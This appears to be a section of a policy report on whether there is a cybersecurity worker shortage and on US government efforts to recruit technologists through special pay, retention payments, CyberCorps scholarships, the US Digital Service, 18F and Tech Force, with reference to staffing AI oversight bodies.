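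Its estimate of unfilled jobs is much lower than the industry's. In 2023 CyberSeek reported 570,000 unfilled positions in the United States and ISC2 reported 480,000. The researchers searched commercial job sites and found between 14,000 and 55,000 open security jobs, depending on the search terms. They declined to rely on CyberSeek or ISC2 because neither publishes enough of its data and methods for anyone to repeat the calculation. Their count also misses some jobs, since a search for "cybersecurity" in job titles won't find a platform engineer who spends half the week on security. But the industry figures are about ten times the top of their range, and search terms are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

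NCSES also found that American colleges awarded about 25,000 degrees and certificates in information security in 2022, 271 percent more than ten years earlier. NCSES suggests that the country may not lack new workers, and that unclear routes into the profession may better explain unfilled jobs. People it interviewed described openings that required a degree, extra certificates and experience in another computing job.

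Britain's official cybersecurity workforce gap is the annual shortfall of people entering the profession. DSIT's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024) estimates that employers needed about 11,600 more people in 2023 to cover growth and departures, and that about 8,100 joined, leaving a gap of 3,500. The estimate a year earlier was about 11,000, and the next report put it at 3,800.

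DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, warns that the total shortage still grows every year as unmet demand accumulates. That is true only if employers keep trying to fill the same posts. Advertisements for core security jobs fell by 33 percent in 2024, which suggests that many employers have given up or made do without.

Judging by the figures in the 2025 report, Britain seems to have more beginners in security than jobs for them. Employers posted an average of 2,698 core security advertisements a month in 2024, and 17 percent of vacancies were open to people with less than a year's experience. That works out to about 5,500 advertisements open to beginners over the year. Universities, training courses and apprenticeships supplied about 9,100 people a year. The imbalance may be smaller than these figures imply, because some employers fill several places from one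 advertisement and some people on training courses already have computing experience. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general lack of recruits.

The UK government published its latest survey on 29 September 2026, based on interviews from the previous autumn. *Nine basic security tasks* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 57 percent of businesses in the survey were not confident about at least one of the nine tasks, up from 49 percent a year earlier. The share was highest for detecting and removing malware, at 38 percent, and lowest for making backups, at 7 percent. Among large businesses, only 24 percent lacked confidence in at least one task. A ten-person company that cannot set up a firewall needs a competent IT contractor, so its difficulties don't show whether an AI oversight body could find a senior security engineer.

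### What would count as a shortage

Economists usually say there is a shortage when employers want to hire more people at current pay than are willing to work for it. A shortage normally shouldn't last, because employers who fail to hire offer more. Suppose companies want 100 engineers at $150,000 but only 80 are willing to work for that. Pay rises to $170,000, at which point companies want 90 engineers and 90 are willing, so the shortage ends. An agency that cannot pay more than $150,000 will still have empty posts and will keep reporting a shortage, even though the wider market no longer has one.

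A real, general shortage should therefore make pay rise faster than prices, keep posts open for a long time, and encourage employers to hire and train beginners.

Pay data provide only weak evidence of a shortage. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20 percent of respondents had received no raise in the past year, 57 percent had received between 1 and 9 percent, and 20 percent had received more than 10 percent. With inflation at 3 percent, anyone whose raise was smaller than that lost real income, as did anyone who got no raise. If employers really needed almost twice as many security staff and could afford to hire them, they would probably be offering much higher pay.

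Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by a consortium that includes the recruitment website Indeed, found that American security advertisements asking for AI skills offered a median salary 14.9 percent above the median for all security advertisements. It did not compare jobs of equal seniority, so part of the difference may be a premium for experience. The pay that frontier AI companies advertise is still the best evidence that top specialists are scarce.

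The number of job advertisements is a rougher guide to demand, and the sources disagree about its direction. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US security advertisements in the first nine months of 2026, the fewest in four years and 26 percent below the same months of 2025. Zorz (2026) notes in *The cyber talent shortage?* that 2025 was unusually strong and that the fall from 2024 was only about 4 percent. CyberSN is a staffing firm that benefits from a busy job market, so its report of a decline is more believable.

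Yet Cisco's consortium found that advertisements across the G7 countries grew by 9.5 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. Timing does not explain the contradiction, because CyberSN's totals imply that US advertisements fell by 23 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and they were also below the previous year's level in each of the next three months. The other G7 countries may have been hiring more, or the job sites used for the two counts may attract different employers. Claims about whether overall demand is rising or falling deserve little confidence until someone reconciles the two counts.

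### Long searches and small budgets

Senior posts stay open for a long time. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters by the SANS Institute, which sells security training, and its certification body, GIAC. In the survey, 55 percent of senior hires took at least six months. When asked which posts were hardest to fill, 27 percent of respondents chose expert roles requiring 15 or more years of experience, and only 4 percent chose entry-level ones. Slow procedures can also lengthen a search, especially in a government that has to arrange security clearances. But if procedures were the main cause, entry-level posts should also be hard to fill.

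In the survey's best-known result, 60 percent of organisations said that not having the right staff was a bigger problem than not having enough staff, while 40 percent, given the same two options, chose the opposite. The gap had been four percentage points a year earlier. The increase may reflect a different mix of respondents or a change in the questions, rather than skills becoming much scarcer. Over the same period, the share of organisations reporting that regulation affected their hiring rose from 40 to 95 percent, which is hard to believe as a real change and may have the same cause.

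A lack of money limits hiring at least as much as a lack of candidates. When ISC2 asked in 2025 why teams lacked skills, 30 percent of respondents said they could not find the right people, 29 percent said they did not have the budget to hire enough people, and another 10 percent said they could find suitable candidates but not afford them. Budget cuts affected 36 percent of all organisations and 41 percent of those in government.

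Public bodies seem to have trouble with both budgets and hiring. SANS Institute's *Only 1 in 3 Government Cybersecurity Programs Are Fully Funded* (2026) reports on a survey of 417 people who work in American federal, state and local security programmes. Budget limits were the main obstacle for 63 percent, and more than half had difficulty recruiting and retaining qualified staff. Although 55 percent said their organisation had fully implemented its security strategy, only 22 percent thought it could carry the strategy out at scale. Nicholson (2026), in *SANS 2026 Cybersecurity Readiness in Government Survey Insights*, partly blames hiring processes that struggle to compete with private salaries. Many of these programmes would have to fund higher salaries from a budget that is already too small, so they could end up with fewer, though better, engineers.

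### Beginners, and what AI does to their jobs

If employers were short of people in general, they would be training newcomers. The surveys and advertisements suggest that most prefer candidates with experience.

| Source | Beginners | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2024 | 17% of advertisements, down from 25% in 2022 | 63% of advertisements asked for 2–6 years |
| Cisco's consortium, G7, Oct 2025–Mar 2026 | Junior-titled advertisements up 5.9% | Senior-titled advertisements up 65% |
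| SANS, 2026 | 4% found entry-level posts hardest to fill | 27% found expert posts hardest to fill |

The 65 percent rise is less dramatic than it looks, because advertisements with a senior title made up only 6.7 percent of the total and so account for less than half of the overall growth. Employers may also have started using the word "senior" more often. Junior titles made up just 0.7 percent. The British figures are more persuasive because they record the experience employers asked for, regardless of job title.

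In the United States, CyberSN classified 9.5 percent of security job advertisements as entry level in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 24.1 percent in governance, risk and compliance, but only 7.3 percent in defence, the category for engineers and analysts who run security controls. Newcomers therefore have a much better chance of starting in compliance than in work that leads directly to an engineering job.

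AI is changing the junior analyst's job in particular. Cisco's consortium describes AI agents taking over the repetitive work of sorting alerts and looking up threats, while the analyst supervises them and checks their conclusions. Among organisations in the SANS survey whose roles had changed, 32 percent had reduced the number of analysts and 22 percent the number of incident responders. But only 16 percent reported that AI had reduced their total headcount, and some were also adding AI security specialists.

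AI probably did not start the decline in entry-level hiring, though it may now make the decline permanent. The British share was already falling between 2022 and 2024, when few security teams could have handed much of their work to agents. In the summer of 2025, only 28 percent of ISC2's respondents regularly used AI security tools. Tight budgets better explain the early part of the decline, since a team with money for one recruit will usually choose someone who needs little training.

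AI may also be reducing demand for experienced staff. US advertisements for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, fell by nearly half in 2026, according to Zorz. Anthropic describes its Claude Mythos Preview model as better at finding vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, so some employers may be buying AI tools instead of hiring testers. Cuts in security spending could also explain the fall, because companies often treat penetration tests as an occasional purchase.

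James Lyne, chief executive of the SANS Institute, fears that if too few people learn the basics now, the profession will run out of senior staff later. But alert analysis is only one way into the profession. In ISC2's sample, 56 percent of security professionals had come from IT jobs, and 36 percent had taken on security duties while still in an IT job. Software companies also train people who later become security or reliability engineers. Fewer analyst posts would therefore reduce the future supply of security engineers, but probably by less than the decline in posts suggests. If AI also reduces junior programming jobs, the supply will fall further.

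### Who gains from the word "shortage"

Critics of the shortage figures can point to the business interests behind them. ISC2 certifies professionals and CompTIA sells courses and certificates, so both gain if students believe that millions of jobs are open to them. Much of the survey data comes from managers, who have a reason to want bigger teams. About half of ISC2's respondents in 2025 were managers or executives, while 5 percent were junior staff. Graduates lose out when they pay for certificates and then find that employers want five years of experience.

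Rob Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, has criticised the industry for talking about millions of unfilled jobs. He wants employers to invest in training their existing staff, and SANS sells such training. The "skills gap" diagnosis is therefore no more independent than the headcount gap. Nearly any security team could truthfully say that it lacks some skill, and 95 percent did in ISC2's survey.

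These interests are a good reason to distrust the headline totals, but evidence from researchers with no commercial interest suggests that experienced engineers are still not easy to hire. NCSES researchers estimated that only 2,500 to 74,000 people who had recently worked in security were unemployed, roughly 2 percent on either the narrow or the broad definition of the workforce. That figure excludes graduates who have never had a security job, so low unemployment among experienced staff is compatible with many beginners looking for work.

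Both sides can be largely right, because a beginner cannot do a senior engineer's job. A bank that needs someone to redesign its login system may have 300 applications from recent graduates and none from anyone it would trust with the work. Training more graduates would add applicants, but they could not fill the post for at least several years, and then only if somebody had hired and trained them in the meantime.

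### The scarcity that affects an oversight body

National totals hardly matter to an employer that needs a few dozen people. Forty engineers would be 0.03 percent of Britain's estimated security workforce of 143,000. UK AISI can also outbid most employers in that market, since its technical pay scale starts at £65,000 and the median advertised salary for core security jobs was £55,000 in 2024. It should have little trouble finding capable analysts or mid-level security staff.

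An oversight body will have difficulty hiring people who have designed secure systems for years and can also contain an AI agent that is trying to get out. Demand for them is growing even where the rest of the market is shrinking. By CyberSN's count, US advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled in 2026, to about 2,400 over nine months. Lee reported more than 2,500 active advertisements on one day in March. The two counts are evidently based on different definitions or places, so neither is a reliable total. The job barely existed three years ago, so few people can have long experience of it, and many of those who do probably work at the AI companies that an oversight body examines.

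Reliability engineers hardly appear in these statistics. The nearest category in CyberSN's report is DevSecOps, the practice of building security into how a company develops and releases software. CyberSN counted 24,317 DevSecOps job advertisements in nine months, ten times as many as for AI security engineers. An oversight body competes for these people with almost every company that runs its own software, but it also has far more of them to choose from.

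UK AISI is willing to teach security to good software engineers, but this helps only if someone on the staff is experienced enough to teach them and check their work. The first three or four senior engineers are therefore worth much more to a new body than the next twenty, and the case for paying above the normal scale is strongest for them.

The weak job market of 2025 and 2026 may have made security engineers easier to recruit. A third of ISC2's respondents at cloud companies reported security layoffs in 2025, as did 31 percent of those in hardware and software development. Across the whole sample, only 66 percent thought they were likely to stay with their employer for two years. An oversight body with funded posts could approach engineers who have lost a job or expect to, since they would be comparing a government salary with an uncertain job search rather than an offer from Anthropic.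 CAISSI could not do this at the end of September 2026 because it was not hiring.

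## Audits of special pay, fast hiring and scholarships

The US government has tried to compete for security staff with higher pay ceilings, extra pay for employees who might leave, and scholarships that require students to work for the government after graduating. It hired far fewer people than planned under a new pay system with a higher ceiling, and some of the extra pay went to staff who did not qualify for it. Most scholarship graduates got public jobs until agencies cut hiring in 2025.

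Much of the evidence comes from auditors, who can establish whether an agency followed its rules and whether the money reached the intended people. They usually cannot tell how many of those people would have joined or stayed anyway, because that requires comparing them with a similar group who were offered nothing.

### A pay system for security staff

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took seven years to prepare its Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which opened in November 2021. The General Schedule bases pay on the duties of a job, but the new system bases it on the applicant's skills and what other employers pay for them. DHS assesses those skills through tests and simulated tasks. A skilled applicant without a degree can therefore start on higher pay than a less skilled one with long service.

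The pay ceiling was normally the Vice President's salary, which was $255,800 in 2021, 48 percent above the General Schedule cap. Frontier AI companies now advertise much higher salaries for senior engineers, but the ceiling was high enough to compete with many banks and manufacturers.

Yet by August 2022 DHS had hired only four people, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow to make hires* (2022). Another 17 had accepted jobs and were going through background checks. DHS had hoped to make 150 offers by the end of September. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) reports 21 hires in that first fiscal year, possibly those four plus the 17, and about 80 by April 2023. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*, written about ten years after Congress approved the system, reports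 345 offers and 189 employees. The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, later put the total at several hundred, compared with an expected 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

Many beginners were interested, but the new system had only about 75 entry-level DHS posts, so a general lack of applicants does not explain the slow start. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend government networks and vital services, hired 516 people in 2022, nearly all of them by other routes. CISA's ordinary hiring brought in far more people than the new system, which was designed to hire faster and pay more. The comparison is rough because some of the 516 did not work in security.

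Angie Bailey, a former DHS personnel chief, thought such problems were inevitable when an organisation changes its whole personnel system. DHS had to design new tests, train managers to use them and set pay without the familiar grades, while still running its existing hiring system. UK AISI's technical allowance is much easier to introduce because it adds money to an ordinary civil service salary.

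The people DHS hired seem to have stayed. ExecutiveGov reports that 94 percent remained after two years, a higher rate than is usual in the technology industry. However, only the earliest recruits can have been there that long. If there were 34 of them, 94 percent means that 32 stayed, and two more departures would have lowered the rate to 88 percent. Also, about half of all the system's hires were entry-level staff, who are less likely to have much better offers elsewhere.

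Other agencies complained that the system took staff from them. Kiran Ahuja, then head of OPM, said DHS's higher pay put other agencies at a disadvantage. An engineer who moves from the Treasury to DHS for a raise counts as a success for the system but adds nothing to the government's total capacity. An AI oversight body that recruits mainly from other public agencies would have the same effect, although such moves could still be worthwhile if the oversight work is more urgent.

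In February 2025 the government dismissed about 130 CISA employees who were still in their trial period. According to CBS News, they included people recruited through the talent system and others who had left seven-figure private salaries to join. Some engineers will evidently accept a very large pay cut, which is consistent with the economic models.

When CISA ended its separate retention payments in late 2025, it said it would still use the talent system to recruit, hire and keep security staff. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that it was unclear how many existing employees would transfer. CISA was hiring again by September 2026, but press accounts of its new recruits do not give the number who came through the system.

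### Extra pay for people who might leave

CISA's predecessor introduced the retention payments in 2015 for employees with specialised security skills who were likely to leave for a job at a company. According to MeriTalk, eligible employees received an extra 10 percent of their pay for the duties of their position, or 20 to 25 percent if they had unusual skills. The payments totalled more than $138 million over fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

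In September 2025 the inspector general reported that CISA had failed to target its retention pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025). FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA* reports that at least 240 employees of CISA's mission support office received $21,000 to $25,000 a year without being eligible. CISA also paid $1.4 million in unexplained back pay to 348 people and did not check each year whether recipients still qualified.

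The published figures do not establish MeriTalk's claim that most of the $138 million went to the wrong people. If all 240 employees had received the money in each of the five years, their payments would have totaled $25 million to $30 million, about a fifth of the $138 million. The real share could be higher or lower. Smalley reports in *DHS inspector general* that CISA's personnel office had kept no records of who received the payments and how much they got, so the auditors could not break down the total.

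A broad payment is a poor way to keep the people most likely to leave. Suppose an agency has 100 engineers who each earn $150,000. Ten of them have offers of $180,000 from a bank, and the other 90 plan to stay.

| Payment | Yearly cost | Effect on the ten with offers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to all 100 engineers | $1.5 million | Pay is still $15,000 below the bank's |
| 20% to the ten with offers | $300,000 | Pay equals the bank's |

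The broad payment costs five times as much and keeps none of the ten if they care only about pay. Neither payment would come close to matching a $400,000 offer from a frontier AI company.

Targeting extra pay is harder in practice because managers have to find out who is likely to leave. If the pay depends on having an outside offer, employees have a reason to get one, and some will then accept it. CISA based the higher payments partly on professional certificates, which are easier to check. But a certificate is poor evidence that a company wants to hire someone, and many excellent engineers never get one.

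Some CISA employees told Cybersecurity Dive that the audit lacked context and that the payments were vital. The auditors' case is strong on eligibility and record-keeping, since CISA accepted all eight recommendations, but weaker on whether the payments kept people from leaving. The inspector general wrote that the mismanagement invited the loss of cyber talent, but the reported findings do not compare how many recipients and non-recipients left.

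CISA may also have had good reasons to keep some of the people the rules excluded. Its mission support offices, which handle tasks such as security clearances, were overworked by September 2026 and among its hiring priorities. An agency that cannot clear new engineers will struggle to hire them, however much it pays. That would justify a separate payment for clearance staff, but not giving them money reserved for security specialists.

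CISA announced in December 2025 that it would end the payments, which then covered nearly half its workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). If the payments had been keeping people, departures should have risen among those who lost the money and stayed about the same among similar colleagues who had never received it. To test this, researchers would need a list of past recipients, and the results would be harder to interpret because the government was cutting CISA's staff for other reasons at the same time.

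### What agencies know about their own staff

GAO, Congress's audit office, has repeatedly found that agencies don't know whether their efforts to recruit and keep security staff work. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025) examined the five civilian departments with the most cybersecurity employees: Commerce, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury, and Veterans Affairs. All five reported inadequate funding and difficulty recruiting and retaining staff. All had tried to fix these problems, but none had evaluated whether their efforts worked.

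GAO also checked whether the departments followed 15 recommended practices for workforce planning. DHS followed 14, while each of the others followed fewer than half. But DHS also ran the talent system and, through CISA, the retention payments, so following the practices evidently does not guarantee that a department will hire quickly or spend well. GAO's scores are therefore a poor guide to which departments can recruit.

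The Commerce Department, to which CAISSI belongs, expects to complete its first cybersecurity workforce analysis in December 2026 and to finish assessing whether its remedies work in February 2030. CAISSI may well know its own staffing needs much sooner, since it is small enough for a manager to list every engineer by name. But it will have little evidence from the department about which recruitment methods to copy.

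GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) covers 23 civilian agencies, and 22 of them had incomplete data on contractors or none at all. Seventeen had no standard procedure for deciding which employees count as cyber staff. As of April 2024, the agencies reported at least these numbers:

| | Staff | Yearly cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees | 63,934 | $9.3 billion | about $145,000 |
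| Contractors | 4,151 | $5.2 billion | about $1,250,000 |

The last column divides cost by staff and gives an average of $1.25 million a year per contractor. No agency pays that much, so the contractor count must be very incomplete. At a more plausible $200,000 each, $5.2 billion would pay for 26,000 people, although some of the money may have bought things other than labour. Without a complete count, the government cannot tell whether an agency that loses 100 engineers has cut its capacity or hired the same people back through a contractor at a higher price.

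Twenty-two of the 23 agencies had special initiatives for recruiting, training or keeping cyber staff. Nine had evaluated some aspect of the initiatives' costs, benefits or performance, and five had used the results to justify expanding an initiative. This is slightly better than the finding for the five large departments, but most initiatives had not been evaluated. As of April 2026, all of GAO's recommendations for better data and evaluation were still open.

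OPM built an online dashboard in 2023 so agencies could see and compare their cyber workforces. For GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026), auditors picked six agencies at random, two from each of three spending levels, and found that only the General Services Administration used the dashboard. OPM did not use it either, did not know how many other agencies with access did, and had no estimate of its cost. The National Science Foundation (NSF), one of the five agencies that did not use the dashboard, had referred Congress to it for workforce statistics two months earlier.

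Six agencies are too small a sample to estimate precisely how many use the dashboard, but the sample does suggest that a new data tool does little good if the agencies that supply the data don't find it helpful. An oversight body with fifty engineers could learn more from a simple spreadsheet of each offer, the salary, the reason for any refusal, and when and why people leave.

### How long hiring takes

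GAO's *DHS Hiring* (2024) reports that DHS missed its average time-to-hire targets for nine of 13 priority jobs in fiscal year 2022. Those jobs include Border Patrol agents, and some require medical exams or lie detector tests, so the result is only a rough guide to hiring engineers.

The figures are also hard to compare, because some parts of DHS measure hiring time from when they announce a job and others from when they receive applications. If an agency advertises for 45 days and the new employee starts 120 days after the deadline, hiring took 165 days counted from the announcement, but 120 days counted from an application that arrived on the last day. In 2024 DHS standardised its reporting requirements and moved all its hiring to a single software platform.

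Agencies also lose candidates during long waits. DHS took six months to make the talent system's first hire. If one in ten waiting candidates took another job each month, 81 percent would remain after two months and 53 percent after six. To fill ten posts, an agency would need to make about 12 offers with a two-month wait and about 19 with a six-month wait. The best candidates probably drop out fastest because they have the most alternatives, so delay may reduce the quality of recruits as well as their number.

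In September 2026 about 250 people had tentative offers from CISA and were waiting for start dates, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). That was about 40 percent of the 600 hires the homeland security secretary had said in June he wanted. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the wait to clearance. CISA had therefore found many of the people it wanted, and higher salaries would not have let them start sooner.

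DHS prolongs some hiring delays by repeating checks. Its component agencies differ on whether they accept one another's security clearances and medical checks, according to FEDagent, so a candidate approved by one may have to repeat the process at another. GAO also found that the department's records did not show why a component had rejected an earlier check, so DHS could not easily tell whether a rejection reflected a real security concern or habit.

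Some recruits can start before their full background investigation is complete, if DHS approves them after an initial check. An AI oversight body could do the same for a reliability engineer, who might spend the first few months improving the software that runs evaluations of publicly available models. This would not work for posts that involve secret intelligence from the first day, such as the CAISSI post open only to applicants who already had a top-secret clearance.

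### Scholarships in return for government work

CyberCorps Scholarship for Service pays for up to three years of study in cybersecurity or a related field, including tuition and living costs. Graduates must work in an approved public-sector cybersecurity job for as long as they held the scholarship, starting within 18 months of graduation. Anyone who does not complete the service has to repay the money, and any unpaid amount becomes a loan. Agencies can hire these graduates without a competitive hiring process, which removes one of the usual causes of delay.

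The programme enrolled its first 31 students in 2001 and had produced 5,341 graduates by October 2025, according to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). NSF runs the programme with OPM and DHS. The National Security Agency has hired the most graduates, at 846. CISA has hired 135, and the whole Commerce Department has hired 72.

NSF reports a placement rate of 95.3 percent, but this leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking for work within the 18-month limit. Including them lowers the rate to about 88 percent. Some of the 410 will find jobs, so neither figure is exact, but the lower one is more useful for judging 2025 because the headline rate counts recent graduates only once they find a job or reach the deadline.

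Of the graduates who started their first qualifying job between 2015 and October 2025, 55 percent did so within three months of graduating and another 26 percent within six. About 3 percent took more than 18 months. These figures exclude graduates who never found a qualifying job, so they make the average search look shorter than it was.

The retention record is much weaker. In a 2025 survey of people who had finished their required service one to eight years earlier, 48 percent said they had stayed in their first position for less than three years. Many of them may still work for the government, because NSF counted a move to a different position with the same employer, such as from security engineer to team leader, as leaving.

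It is also unclear whether the people who answer these surveys are typical. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022) found that response rates of 32 to 50 percent in surveys of CyberCorps graduates were too low to give reliable results on retention. If 40 percent of graduates reply and half of those who reply have stayed, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. People who have left for a company may be less likely to reply to a government survey, which would make retention look better than it is.

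In the programme's latest evaluation, 72 percent of supervisors said its graduates were better employees than others in similar positions. This is encouraging, but universities award the scholarships competitively, so the students may have been more capable to begin with. Some would also have joined the government without a scholarship. Comparing recipients with applicants who narrowly missed getting one would give a better estimate of how many people entered public service because of the scholarships.

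The scholarships depend on agencies having jobs to offer. At the programme's January 2024 job fair, 835 students met representatives from 84 agency booths. The fair a year later, shortly before President Trump froze federal hiring, had 946 students but only 72 booths. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that NASA, the health department and a defence contracting agency were among the agencies that cancelled offers from February 2025. Some graduates could count jobs in state or local government towards their service, but participants told CyberScoop that those were just as scarce.

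Graduates therefore risked having to repay their scholarships because the government would not hire them. During the government shutdown that autumn, OPM promised a "mass deferment" to give them more time, CyberScoop reported. OPM also said that it had not yet moved any scholars into repayment, according to MeriTalk. CISA then opened 100 roles to CyberCorps students and graduates. That helped, but four times as many graduates as there were roles were still looking in October, and current students could apply too.

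NSF paused new enrolment in the scholarship programme in autumn 2025 and lifted the pause in January 2026. The programme now covers AI as well as cybersecurity, including the security of AI systems, so future graduates should be better prepared for work at an oversight body. But they will still be beginners, and oversight bodies find experienced engineers hardest to recruit. Those who graduated between 2020 and 2025 earned about $85,000 on average, far less than experienced engineers earn.

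*The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that university staff who lead CyberCorps programmes want CyberCorps to support more doctoral students and the government to deal with clearance delays. More doctoral places could help an oversight body that needs researchers. For reliability engineers, a scholarship followed by several years of running large systems would probably be more useful, but the service requirement starts soon after graduation and most of the largest systems belong to companies. The government could let some graduates work in industry first and serve later, but it would then have to compete with their company salaries, and some might prefer to repay the scholarship.

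## Histories of government technology units and the US cyber agency

CyberCorps mostly supplies beginners. To get experienced engineers, the US government has also recruited from technology companies for tours of duty, which are fixed terms of usually one to four years. For a decade, small US units found enough people willing to take a pay cut on these terms. Then in 2025, after a change of administration, several of those units closed or lost most of their staff, although their pay was no less competitive than before. Britain and Singapore built permanent units instead, and Singapore also tries to match market pay.

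### The US Digital Service

President Obama founded the US Digital Service (USDS) in August 2014, after engineers from technology companies had helped fix HealthCare.gov, the government's failing health insurance website. Its first administrator, Mikey Dickerson, had managed site reliability engineers at Google. USDS recruited mid-career and senior technologists, sent them to agencies with urgent problems and normally employed them for two years.

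Joining the US Digital Service almost always meant a significant pay cut, according to Scripps News' *Inside DOGE’s ‘hostile takeover’ of the US Digital Service* (2025), which draws on interviews with seven current and former employees. In 2025 the unit offered $120,000 to $195,000 a year (Newsmax, 2025, citing *Wired*). An engineer who could earn $400,000 at a company would have given up at least half of that. But neither outlet gives the recruits' previous pay, so many may have given up much less.

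By its own count, USDS hired more than 700 people in its first ten years, or about 70 a year, and had 230 serving in 2024. If its staff averaged 150 over the decade (an assumption, since the unit grew), people stayed a little over two years on average. About 470 had left by 2024, and more than 50 of them, at least one in ten, had taken new federal jobs improving public services.

USDS had more requests for help than it could take on. In fiscal year 2023 it received over 100 and took on 49 projects. Its staff found a technical error that had caused more than 400,000 children in 29 states to lose their public health insurance, and they designed the tax authority's free filing website. Twelve people spent three years on a tool for reporting COVID-19 tests, which USDS credits with saving 400,000 hours of testers' time. At about 1,800 working hours a year each, the team put in roughly 65,000 hours,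 or one hour for about every six saved.

Some of USDS's other claims are harder to believe. It attributed a 60 percent rise in infant formula availability to the work of 11 people over five months in 2022, but factories and importers were also increasing supply at the time. USDS also chose which results to publish and had an interest in protecting its budget.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed the US Digital Service (USDS) the US DOGE Service and used it to house the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group. DOGE staff interviewed the existing employees for 15 minutes each and asked which colleagues were not worth keeping. More than 160 people worked at USDS on inauguration day, according to Scripps News' sources, and 79 remained by 14 March. Because staff serve two-year terms, a unit of that size would normally lose about 12 people in eight weeks.

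Some of the others had been dismissed, so the fall overstates how many chose to leave. But Itir Cole, who had worked on health software, resigned because DOGE had turned nonpartisan experts into "a political vehicle". In the pay-cut rule from the economic models, public pay g had not changed, but d, the largest pay cut she would accept, had fallen because the job was no longer the one she had agreed to do for that pay.

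USDS had about 70 employees in January 2026 and was recruiting again for two-year terms, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026). The cost-cutting group shut down on 4 July 2026, as its founding order required, but USDS, which predated it, continued under the DOGE name. A former engineer told Nextgov/FCW that USDS was now a different organisation, even if it still worked on some of the old projects.

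### 18F

The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, opened 18F in 2014 as a technology consultancy for other agencies. It hired engineers and designers for terms of up to four years on federal pay scales, and let many of them work far from Washington. They helped build Login.gov, a single account for using federal services, and Cloud.gov, a platform where agencies can run software without building their own servers.

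18F was supposed to cover its costs by charging the agencies it helped. In 2016 the General Services Administration's inspector general found that 18F had lost more than $31 million since its launch. Good engineers were willing to join, but the unit struggled to find enough paid work for them. An oversight body with its own budget doesn't need paying clients, though it depends on whoever sets the budget.

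The parent agency closed 18F, which had about 90 staff, in March 2025, after Musk posted that the group had been "deleted". Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) lists several other losses that year. The Defense Digital Service, a similar unit at the Pentagon, closed after mass resignations. The Social Security Administration closed its technology-focused Office of Transformation, and the tax authority had lost over 2,000 technology workers by June.

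### US Tech Force

In December 2025 the same administration announced a tour-of-duty programme, US Tech Force. OPM planned to recruit 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. OPM tests applicants centrally, and individual agencies then hire them, pay them and choose their projects. Within about a week more than 25,000 people had expressed interest, though doing so takes less effort than applying.

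Tech Force pays beginners well. It hires people at GS-14, the second-highest grade of the General Schedule, for $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). (The top figure must be rounded, since pay is capped at $197,200.) The US Digital Corps, an older program for early-career technologists, started its Washington fellows at $86,000. The first Tech Force recruit at OPM had graduated from college the year before. Many recent graduates would earn less than $150,000 at a company, so Tech Force's hiring is weak evidence of whether people will accept a pay cut to serve the public.

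Progress was slow at first, as the published counts show.

| Date in 2026 | Recruits |
|---|---|
| May | 10 at work, 180–200 hired |
| June | about 60 at work |
| About 1 July | 125 hired |
| 17 November | about 500 at work |

The May count came from the programme's director. The lower July count came from an OPM spokesperson, quoted in NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* (2026). The two officials probably meant different things by "hired". The November count came from OPM's director, Scott Kupor, reported in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

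Between June and November, agencies hired almost 90 people a month. At that rate Tech Force would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, when its earliest recruits will be halfway through their terms. It could then stay at that size by hiring about 42 people a month. The programme missed its first deadline badly, but it could still become much larger than any earlier American unit. 1,000 recruits would replace only about 5 percent of the nearly 20,000 technology workers who left the government in 2025.

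The delays came after OPM had found candidates. Tech Force uses a hiring authority that avoids ranking all applicants, but officials still complained about long onboarding and the preference for veterans. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, had predicted such trouble. It cited a similar programme, the Presidential Management Fellows, in which OPM picked the finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. Over ten years, on average, half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some finalists may have taken other jobs while they waited.

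About 40 companies now support Tech Force, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. They offer training, promise to consider former recruits for jobs and can lend experienced managers, who take leave from the company. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved a plan to let these managers keep their deferred compensation, such as shares they have not yet received. The plan could greatly reduce the income they give up by joining. In the earlier comparison of five employers, an Anthropic engineer received $200,000 a year in shares. If the engineer kept receiving those shares while earning $197,200 in a government job, their income would be about $397,000 before pension contributions.

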